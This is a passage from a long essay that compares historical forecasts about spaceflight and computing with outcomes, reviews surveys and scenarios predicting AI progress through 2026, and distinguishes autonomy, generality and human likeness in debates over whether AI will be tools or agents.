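| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 10 / 11 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 14 / 10 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 1 / 16 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 "only unmanned ships will have landed on Mars". He also predicted that a crewed expedition would be in preparation by then. The same year, the RAND space panel expected a crew on Mars by 1990. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's prediction, but it was generous to count the part about a crewed expedition as correct, since no government had a funded crewed mission to Mars in 2014. Clarke had also expected machines to go first, predicting in 1950 that uncrewed craft would make the first surveys of the planets.

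Heinlein's record shows that a forecast's score can depend on whether it is read as a claim about feasibility or about use. Around 1950 he wrote that interplanetary travel was waiting at the reader's front door, and added, "It’s yours when you pay for it." Arb's scorer took this to mean cheap commercial travel and marked it wrong. A critic argued that Heinlein meant money was the only obstacle, which would make the forecast a defensible claim about feasibility.

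Karnofsky concluded that the three writers' record was "fine" overall, although Heinlein's was bad. He thought this and other audits showed that people often get 40 to 50 percent of their interesting predictions right but present them with far too much confidence. He did not ask Arb to score that confidence, so his verdict on Kahn and Wiener is milder than Muehlhauser's, even though both accept the figure of 45 percent.

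A software engineer's audit from the same year found much lower accuracy among a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. It rated the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7 percent accurate, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 percent and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10 percent. Several others had made almost no predictions that anyone could score.

The two audits reached different results partly because their scoring rules differed. The engineer counted near misses as wrong and left out statements that something "may well" happen, some of which Arb had marked as right. But counting every ambiguous case against Asimov lowers his score only from 44 to 35 percent, and even the engineer accepted that the science-fiction writers would stay well ahead of the futurists under stricter marking. Most of the difference therefore comes from which forecasters each audit assessed. The futurists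 tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they did not know well.

The engineer found better results among people writing about their own industry. One programmer got about half of his predictions right. However, the engineer chose these people from memory, and probably remembered them for their successes.

The method of counting also affects how accurate forecasts appear. Volunteers graded 105 predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019. About 12 percent of all their votes were for "true", but only three of the 105 predictions (about 3 percent) come out as "true" when the votes on each are averaged.

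No audit on the scale of Mullins's or Arb's appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026, but language models may greatly reduce the labor needed for new ones. Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In early 2025, Spicer's *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report* used AI models to find and score the predictions in one short article by Asimov. The models found 10 of Arb's 14 predictions and gave seven of those the same score. They were generally stricter than Arb's scorers. Spicer tested only that article, and the models were out of date by late 2026, so an automated audit today could probably be much larger and more consistent.

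### Confident claims of impossibility

These audits mostly measure one error, predicting things that do not happen. The opposite error is confidently calling something impossible or far away shortly before somebody does it. None of the forecasts in Mullins's data predicted that an event would not happen before a certain time.

Some famous forecasts were too pessimistic. Wilbur Wright recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two flew in 1903. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of getting power from atoms as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor ran nine years later.

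*Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Wright was so close to the problem that he noticed every difficulty and mistook his own ignorance of a solution for evidence that a solution was far off. The post also describes scientists who agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say that some technology is more than fifty years away. These claims conflict because someone who knows little about when a technology will arrive should allow for an early date as well as a late one.

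Commenters objected that the examples were cherry-picked. They pointed out that nobody had counted the pessimistic forecasts that came true, and that five years before the first Moon landing most people could see it was a few years away. The author partly agreed and withdrew the claim that the scientists were overconfident, because judging this would require knowing how their other predictions had turned out.

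The best evidence on this dispute is an older paper, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which checked predictions by Americans and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy from predictions of change. If that holds generally, sceptical predictions are not a safer default. Technical expertise made little difference, which counts against the engineer's view that knowing a field well is the main requirement for forecasting it.

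Calculation can sometimes correct this kind of pessimism. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, recommends working out in detail how someone could build a future technology, and gives two examples from spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky derived an equation for rocket motion and showed that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Clarke described a worldwide system of relay satellites about 19 years before one existed. Epoch AI acknowledges that it selected these successes and that the failures might look much worse. It also notes that showing a technology is possible is easier than predicting when it will exist. A correct calculation also doesn't settle what form the technology will take. Clarke worked out the right orbit for his relay stations but described them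 as crewed.

### Why forecasts about computing did better

Albright attributes the success of the computing forecasts to steady trends. By 1967 computers had been getting cheaper and more capable for years, and Kahn and Wiener could extend those trends. Lower costs also let more people experiment, which led to further improvements. Launch costs showed no such trend before the Falcon 9.

Mullins's results seem to support this, since extending numerical trends was the most successful of the main methods, but half of its successes came from one NASA report, *Outlook for Space*. It got 19 of 28 forecasts right, so forecasts about space don't always fail. Without that report, the method's success rate falls from 48 percent to 37 percent, about the same as for models.

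Trends can also stop. In 1972 the US Department of the Interior assumed that the country's energy use would keep growing by 3.6 percent a year, as it had for two decades. It therefore forecast that the country would use 201 exajoules in 2000, according to Berkeley Lab. Actual use was about half that, after the oil crises of the 1970s changed how Americans used energy.

Forecasters who get a trend right may still misjudge what people will buy. Dixon was roughly right that telephone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly expected households to install many of them. Wise found the same weakness on a larger scale, with predictions about the effects of technology significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The fall in launch prices, which led to thousands of satellites and few astronauts, fits this pattern. Knowing that costs will fall helps forecasters most when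 they already know people want more of the product.

Another explanation is that computers spread through millions of small purchases, whereas a Mars expedition needs one government to approve and keep funding a huge programme. A single president could therefore end the Mars plan, while a company that decided against buying a computer did not stop others from buying one. Kahn and Wiener's worst forecasts give this some support, because they included missile defence and nuclear excavation, which both depended on governments.

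There are plenty of exceptions, though. Hibernation failed for biological reasons, and Apollo, a huge public programme, kept to its timetable. Food is a small, private purchase, yet Hines noted that forecasts about food in the 1990s looked much like those of the 1970s because people had resisted the changes. Economic forecasts, which depend on millions of private decisions, were the least accurate in Mullins's audit. Nobody seems to have sorted old forecasts by who would have to pay, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

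Hindsight might also create the difference between fields, because Albright created the nine fields after the forecasts were made. It cannot have affected which forecasts he scored, since Kahn and Wiener fixed the list in 1967, but the forecasts in some fields may have been easier than those in others. Widespread business use of computers was a fairly safe prediction because many large companies already used them in 1967, whereas nobody had put a person into hibernation for even an hour. Without a survey of what other experts expected in 1967, nobody can tell how much of the 80 percent reflects foresight rather than easier questions.

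Hindsight influences which old forecasts people choose as precedents. Kahn and Wiener put interplanetary travel and business computers on the same list and called both very likely. People can now cite the first as a warning or the second as encouragement, depending on which they want.

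## How forecasts about AI have fared

Muehlhauser (2016) traced the best-known early predictions about AI to their sources and read them in context. He concluded that optimism about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how extreme it was. He was testing the common belief that AI researchers have always promised too much, which many people take as a reason to trust today's forecasts less.

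### The optimism of 1956 to 1973

Some founders of the field expected a machine as intelligent as a person within a couple of decades. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would write music that critics admired. In 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". But he expected people to keep many jobs even then, including manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face services, because machines would have less of an advantage there. His modest forecast of how machines would be used has held up much better than his forecast of what they would be able to do.

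Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, but he denied saying it. The same article claimed that the robot Shakey could travel about the Moon for months without guidance, although it could barely get down a straight corridor.

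Other experts were more cautious. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists answered the earliest known survey on when human-level AI would arrive. About 27 percent expected it within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that.

| Forecast | Due | What happened | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 | Date only |
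| Minsky, 1967: AI substantially solved | Mid-1990s | Machines came to match experts at much intellectual work in the 2020s | Mostly date |
| Simon, 1960: machines can do any human work | 1980 | Still untrue of much manual work in 2026 | Date, and still open |
| Good, 1962: a machine with a baby's ability to learn grows into a super-scientist | 1978 | Language models learned advanced mathematics from text | Date and substance |
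| Several early researchers: mastering chess reveals the core of human thought | No date | Deep Blue could only play chess | Substance |

The substantive mistakes in forecasts about AI mostly concerned how it would develop. The mathematician I. J. Good thought engineers would first need a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one like a baby, which people would educate. Progress went in nearly the opposite order, with AI systems proving theorems while robots still struggled with housework.

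Presidents turned down Mars before anyone had tried to go, but AI lost its early funding after researchers had tried and failed. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that nobody had managed to translate general scientific text by machine and that there was no immediate prospect of it. The government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation. The early AI forecasts were therefore wrong about what would be feasible by the stated dates, so they do not fit premise 2. Many of the machines they predicted arrived decades late, as did much of what RAND's automation panel expected.

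After about 1973, few experts spoke of human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was about expert systems, narrow programs that businesses could use, so counting it as another failed promise of human-level machines is misleading.

### What AI researchers expected

The largest modern surveys come from Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when machines would reach particular milestones. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, and its response rate was 15 percent according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). In early 2026 it was still the most recent survey on that scale, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026).

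In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Alexander compared forecasts that 352 researchers made in 2016 with events up to 2023. The researchers had done well on 32 milestones. They were too early about as often as too late, and their median date for AI writing a good high-school history essay, 2023, was right. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 percent range.

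The 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones arrived earlier than its median dates and none arrived later. Some had been met before the survey. For example, an AI beat top poker players in 2019, but respondents expected this in 2027. ChatGPT met five more milestones about three months after the survey, and respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a reasonable-sounding delay rather than working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same delay, and not at all if their view of the future had stayed fixed. If Alexander is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky, because a delay of about six years happened to be correct for several tasks.

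The answers also depend on the wording. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents gave even odds that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Even on the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when people had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years away when they had to give a probability for a fixed year. These differences are so large that the exact year means little, though the combined answer's move from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 is still informative.

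### Experts and skilled forecasters

Perhaps AI researchers know the technology but are poor at forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* tests this with a 2022 tournament of 169 experts and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers.

Superforecasters and experts in the field both underestimated AI, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Experts gave 8.6 percent. Across that result and three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

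The same people overestimated green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". Their short-run accuracy also had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so we cannot use these results to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust.

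The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 percent on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score almost as soon as the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each correct answer was worth nearly seven percentage points.

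A later survey round, in April and May 2026, used a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

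The same experts still think AGI is far off. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, their median date for it is 2050. Together, these answers imply only about a 40 percent chance of such agreement by 2050.

### The grading of AI 2027

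In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) made much bolder predictions. They described in detail how AI might progress to automating programming and then far surpassing people during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 50 percent means that something took twice as long as predicted. They put overall progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had risen from 72 to 74.5 percent by mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

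The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean pace of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category so that computing power would not dominate the result. They also graded their own predictions, although they published the individual grades.

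By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. The scenario's largest numerical error was about how much the public would worry about AI. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of that.

METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In the newest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this estimate to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4 percent in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during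 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

This is one measure at one company, and the range is wide. The group's own dates have also moved a lot, later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. People who follow the field full-time can evidently be wrong by a year or two about the near future.

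### Which way the recent errors point

In late summer 2025, 277 experts took part in a forecasting round on AI in science (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize.

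One of them was solved about fourteen months later. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). A 60 percent chance by the end of 2040 does not rule out success in 2026, but with a constant yearly chance, it implies only about a 7 percent chance by that date.

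| Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI proves theorems worthy of top journals by 2066 | Done by November 2026 | About 40 years too slow |
| AI researchers, 2022 | The same by 2037 | Done by November 2026 | About 11 years too slow |
| AI researchers, 2016 | AI folds laundry as well as the best people by 2021 | Not done by 2023 | Too fast |
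| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by July 2025 | Done in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | 33% on hard programming problems by the end of 2030 | Reached soon after the survey closed | About five years too slow |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably too slow |

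Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics, programming and language, and even the boldest have overestimated it only moderately. Optimistic forecasts about physical tasks have been less accurate.

AI can now improve faster than a yearly survey can track. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both scores from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

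### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has graded his own predictions about self-driving cars, AI and human spaceflight every year since he made them in January 2018. In his latest review, the mid-2026 *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he settled seven more and counted 19 still open.

He mostly predicted that things would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. For instance, he said that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he has already marked this prediction correct. He also said that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of American car sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent.

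Brooks's predictions about space have held up for the same reason. In 2018 he wrote that no one would be on Mars using cargo sent ahead of them until at least 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony there until at least 2036. These dates were much later than SpaceX's at the time. He now calls them "wildly optimistic", but expects to mark both predictions as not wrong when those years arrive. A "no earlier than" forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so it counts as correct even if the event happens fifty years later or never. Brooks was too optimistic when he set a deadline, predicting that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026.

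Brooks sometimes has to decide whether an achievement is the one he meant in a forecast. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but remote staff can give them instructions when they get stuck. He argues that this falls short of what companies promised in 2018. His point about autonomy is fair, but deciding what counts leaves him room to judge in his own favour.

His record is good evidence that vehicles, robots and rockets spread more slowly than their makers predict. It does not conflict with the surveys, because few of his 2018 predictions concerned the skills in which AI has advanced fastest, such as mathematics and programming. He has since added a ten-year prediction about large language models and plans to track it until January 2037.

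### Multiplying ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied ten probabilities to get a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. Their arithmetic is correct, but the ten probabilities are hard to choose. The forecast has sixteen years left to run.

Small errors in the same direction compound, so a forecaster who is slightly too cautious at every step ends up with a total that is far too low. Ten steps at about 58 percent each would give the same 0.4 percent. The total would be 2.8 percent at 70 percent each, 11 percent at 80 percent, and 35 percent at 90 percent.

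The error can be even larger when the steps share a cause. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI greatly speeds up research, in which case each of five necessary steps has a 90 percent chance of success. Otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. Considered separately, each step's chance is:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48

Multiplying 48 percent by itself for five steps gives 2.5 percent. But the real chance that all five succeed is:

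0.3 × 0.9⁵ + 0.7 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.18

That is seven times as high. Multiplying the estimates gives the right answer only if the forecaster raises each later one to account for the earlier successes, since each success is evidence that AI is speeding up research. The five estimates should then be 48, 64, 78, 85 and 88 percent. Few people would raise their estimates that steeply intuitively.

Kennedy's decision to fund the Moon landing made the rocket, the lander and the launch site all much more likely at once.

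Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this trap and argued that they had avoided it. For example, they assumed that a world with AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's but also face more risk of war and regulation. However, they doubted that AI would rapidly speed up progress in computer hardware, which is one way their steps could be linked.

Suppose AI did help, and raised the chance of low running costs from 16 to 50 percent, of cheap robots from 60 to 80 percent, and of enough chips and power from 46 to 70 percent. The overall chance would rise from 0.4 to 2.5 percent. Raising both invention steps to 90 percent as well would bring it to 8.6 percent. It would stay below 10 percent because the five possible derailments, such as war and regulation, by themselves limit the chance of success to 38 percent. Those risks would also shrink if the systems arrived well before 2043,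 because a war or a depression would have less time to stop them.

The 0.4 percent figure is therefore probably much too low, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute it, because the predicted outcome requires cheap robots and worldwide deployment.

### Why the records say less about use

Most of these forecasts are about feasibility. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to build the system. Sarma and colleagues describe the date of 2116 for full automation as one that requires economic deployment, but respondents were asked only whether machines could do every job. The 69-year gap between the two survey dates is therefore not an estimate of how long people will take to adopt AI. The AI Futures Project likewise decided in August 2026 to assume, when giving dates, that development goes as fast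 as is technically possible.

The few forecasts about the use of AI have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers forecasts by 421 people, mostly early in their careers, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030. Their median forecasts for five AI tests were mostly close. But they underestimated the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, forecasting $16 billion when the figure was $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern, expecting 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6 percent did.

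Forecasts about the AI market can fail even when the technology advances. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track and only one as clearly wrong. That one was the claim that freely available models would fade. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own forecasts and counts 33 (48 percent) as correct. This is about the same as the rate in the better long-range audits, even though these forecasts looked only a year ahead.

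Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few settled forecasts for checking forecasters' calibration, and hardly any of those concern what buyers choose. The failed forecasts of crewed planetary travel are a weak reason to expect AI's abilities to arrive late, since recent forecasts about mathematics and programming have more often underestimated the pace of progress. But a test score does not show whether a company will pay for a system to do a whole job alone or keep an employee in charge of it.

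## Tools, agents, generality and human likeness told apart

Whether a company keeps an employee in charge of an AI system is a question about the system's autonomy. The phrase "narrow tool or humanlike agent" mixes this question with how many kinds of task the system can do and how much it resembles a person. A driverless taxi fits neither description, because it is autonomous but does only one kind of task and does not resemble a person.

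### Three separate properties

Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without a person deciding or checking. Its length is the number of steps or minutes between human decisions. Its freedom depends on whether the system decides only when to do something, or also how and whether to do it. METR's measure of task length concerns the size of job a model can finish, so it captures neither. A cautious programmer can still check a very capable model every few minutes.

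Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, distinguish five levels of autonomy by what an AI model controls within a larger program:

1. Simple processor: the program displays the model's answer, and a person decides what to do with it.
2. Router: the model chooses between paths that programmers wrote in advance.
3. Tool call: the model chooses a function, such as a web search, and the details to give it.
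4. Multi-step agent: the model decides what to do next and whether to continue.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

Generality is the range of tasks one system can do without engineers building a new one. Mitchell and colleagues call this versatility, and they include in it the subject areas, types of task and media a system can handle, and how well it works with other programs. Generality differs from skill. A chess program can beat every human player but do nothing else, while a poor chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject, but badly.

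Human likeness is how closely a system resembles a person in conduct, persistence (continuing as one individual with a memory of its past), personality or body. Drexler (2019) notes in *Reframing Superintelligence* that living things have to exist continuously, whereas this is optional for AI. A company can start a copy of a program for one job and delete it afterwards. Human likeness doesn't depend on autonomy, since even a simple processor can seem uncannily human, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. None of the three properties requires consciousness or a will of its own, which Naam doubted anyone would pay for.

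The table applies these definitions to seven kinds of system.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Human likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure predictor | Very low: takes in a protein's sequence, gives its shape and stops | Very low | None |
| Chatbot that only answers | Low: stops after each reply | High for anything it can do in words | Some: converses in ordinary language |
| Coding agent | High within a job: writes, runs and tests code | Fairly high: most work that code can do | Little |
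| Robotaxi | High: drives whole trips, with occasional remote help | Very low: drives in certain cities | None |
| Companion chatbot | Low: mostly replies | Fairly high in conversation, low otherwise | High: has a name, a personality and a memory of the user |
| Humanoid robot | From almost none, with a remote operator, to high | Low in most current machines | High in body, often low in conduct |
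| Planetary rover | High for driving, low for choosing where to go | Low | None |

Each property can change while the others stay much the same. The protein predictor and the answering chatbot both stop after producing an answer, but the chatbot can do far more kinds of task. A company can turn that chatbot into a companion by giving it a character and a memory, which hardly affects its autonomy or the range of tasks it can do. The coding agent may run on the same model as the chatbot and differ mainly in how much it does before a person checks its work.

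If each property is either high or low, there are eight possible combinations, and "narrow tool or humanlike agent" covers only a few of them. Of the seven systems in the table, only the protein predictor clearly fits either description. An astronaut has all three properties, so planners in the 1960s could not send one property without the other two. Perseverance's engineers gave the rover a good deal of autonomy for driving and left out the other two.

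### Predictions that advanced AI would be tools

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, assessed the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superintelligent machines. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed such machines would be agents. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

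Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows a person that action, its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out.

He predicted that people would build tools, which he thought should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". Practically all software at the time could run as a tool. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing anything, in which case programmers could leave out the instructions to act. Separately, he recommended building tools because he thought they would be much safer. He argued that a program that only displays its results has no reason to trick anyone. The prediction could fail even if the recommendation is right, since people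 often buy the more dangerous of two products.

Some people objected that a tool would have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend what to collect next. Others said developers would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that this would call for security measures to stop them, but he did not show that developers wouldn't build agents. Gwern later replied with an economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

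Karnofsky had also thought the distinction might explain why so few AI experts shared the institute's concerns. Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, withdrew that explanation after getting to know the field better. He gave technical reasons for doubting the tool approach in a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to earn a high score, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool. Modern neural networks also make it very hard to see how a system reached its answer. He still thought tools had potential but saw a greater risk that they would be infeasible.

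Later systems have borne out parts of both positions. Chatbots that only answered reached a mass public before agents did, and they worked well, so tools were feasible. Developers can still separate advice from action by leaving out the instructions to act, as Karnofsky said in 2012. But a language model does not produce a list of scored actions that a person can inspect, and the explanation it writes may not match the calculation behind its answer. The reasoning behind its advice is therefore hard to see, as he said in 2016 it would be.

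Drexler, who wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, predicted that general ability would come from a large collection of services rather than from one machine. He called this "comprehensive AI services". He argued as follows:

1. Customers value AI for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem.
2. No single service needs every ability.
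3. Meeting demand for new services requires a way of developing new abilities, and AI can increasingly do that development work too.
4. A collection that includes the service of creating new services could therefore eventually do anything a general agent could.
5. So there is little practical reason to build a single agent that keeps modifying itself, which would be harder to make and more dangerous.

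He used translation to show that wide knowledge does not require wide freedom to act. A translator would improve if it knew more psychology, history and geophysics, but its whole job would still be to turn one text into another.

Drexler said that his model both describes how developers work and prescribes how they should. He thought it fortunate that the two agree, because developers adopt safety measures more readily when these don't slow them down. He still expected there to be agents, and counted those with limited tasks among the services. He also thought someone would probably build AGI unless others actively prevented it, because so many people dreamed of doing so. His claim that such a machine would add little practical value is close to the conclusion of the argument from space.

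Drexler was largely wrong about the order of development. He expected developers to reach broad abilities by combining narrower systems, as a self-driving car combines vision with planning. A month after his report came out, OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. Since then, companies have mostly built general models first and adapted them to particular jobs.

Cost helps to explain the change. Suppose a company wants a thousand services. Training a separate model for each at $100 million would cost $100 billion. Training one general model for $5 billion and adapting it to each service for $1 million would cost $6 billion. These prices are invented, but the saving is large whenever adaptation is much cheaper than training from scratch.

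Other parts of Drexler's account have held up better. Companies rent out their models as services, start copies on request, and train the next version separately from the copies in use. He also argued that AI could speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself, and METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic fits that claim. But his prediction is hard to prove wrong, because a coding agent counts as a service too. He conceded that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe AGI agents.

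### The same model as tool and agent

In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak suggested that a language model adds intelligence to its user in the same way that a forklift adds strength. The strongwoman Olga Liashchuk can carry 300 kilograms for 24 metres in under 20 seconds. Barak is much weaker than she is, but he is stronger when he drives a forklift. The model only continues a piece of text, and the user, who can be a person or another AI system, supplies the goal. Developers can also make the model into an agent by training it further or just by writing suitable instructions.

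A typical coding agent works like this:

1. A program gives the model a goal and a list of commands it may use.
2. The model writes one of those commands as text.
3. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text.
4. The model reads the longer text and writes the next command. This continues until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

Mitchell and colleagues give sample code for their five levels. A simple processor needs one line, which prints the model's answer, while a multi-step agent needs a loop that runs another step whenever the model's output calls for one. The software that separates a tool from a basic agent can therefore be very short. Making the agent reliable takes much more work, including reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes tests.

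The forklift comparison fits less well now because of this further training. Barak's case partly depended on developers spending the vast majority of their computing power on teaching models to continue text. They have since put much more into reinforcement learning, so the shared model now has some of the skills of an agent.

Barak expected that if many agents drew most of their intelligence from the same models, a world of many competing agents would be more likely than one dominated by a single agent. He added that such a world might not be safer. So far, many separate agents run on a few companies' models. But agents built on the same model can share its flaws, so many of them may make the same mistake at once.

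The same model can be a tool or an agent, usually depending on how somebody uses it. A programmer can ask a model to explain a fault, then tell the same model to repair it alone. There are many arrangements in between, such as programs that require approval before every command or only before risky ones. If the programmer approves commands without reading them, the system is highly autonomous by the definition above, even though a person is formally in charge. The same is true when someone copies a chatbot's commands into a computer unread.

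Anyone who forecasts that advanced AI will "mostly take the form of tools" therefore needs to specify what they are counting. They could mean the share of models that lack the skills of an agent, which is already small among leading general-purpose models. They could also mean the share of work in which a person makes or checks the important decisions, which might stay large even if every model could work alone.

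Naam objected that decades of research on sentient machines might yield no product. The objection does not apply to autonomy, because developers reached agents by extending chatbots they were already selling, and nobody had to pay for decades of research on agents alone. Customers may still prefer to keep control themselves.

### What people ought to build

The physicist Anthony Aguirre expects companies to build general, autonomous AI and wants governments to stop them. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, with intelligence meaning competence at mental work. He argues that people are so effective because they have all three, and that a machine with all three could replace them entirely. In March 2025 he wrote that existing systems were capable but narrow, general but in need of constant oversight, or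 autonomous but limited in scope. His definition doesn't require human likeness, such as a personality, face or body.

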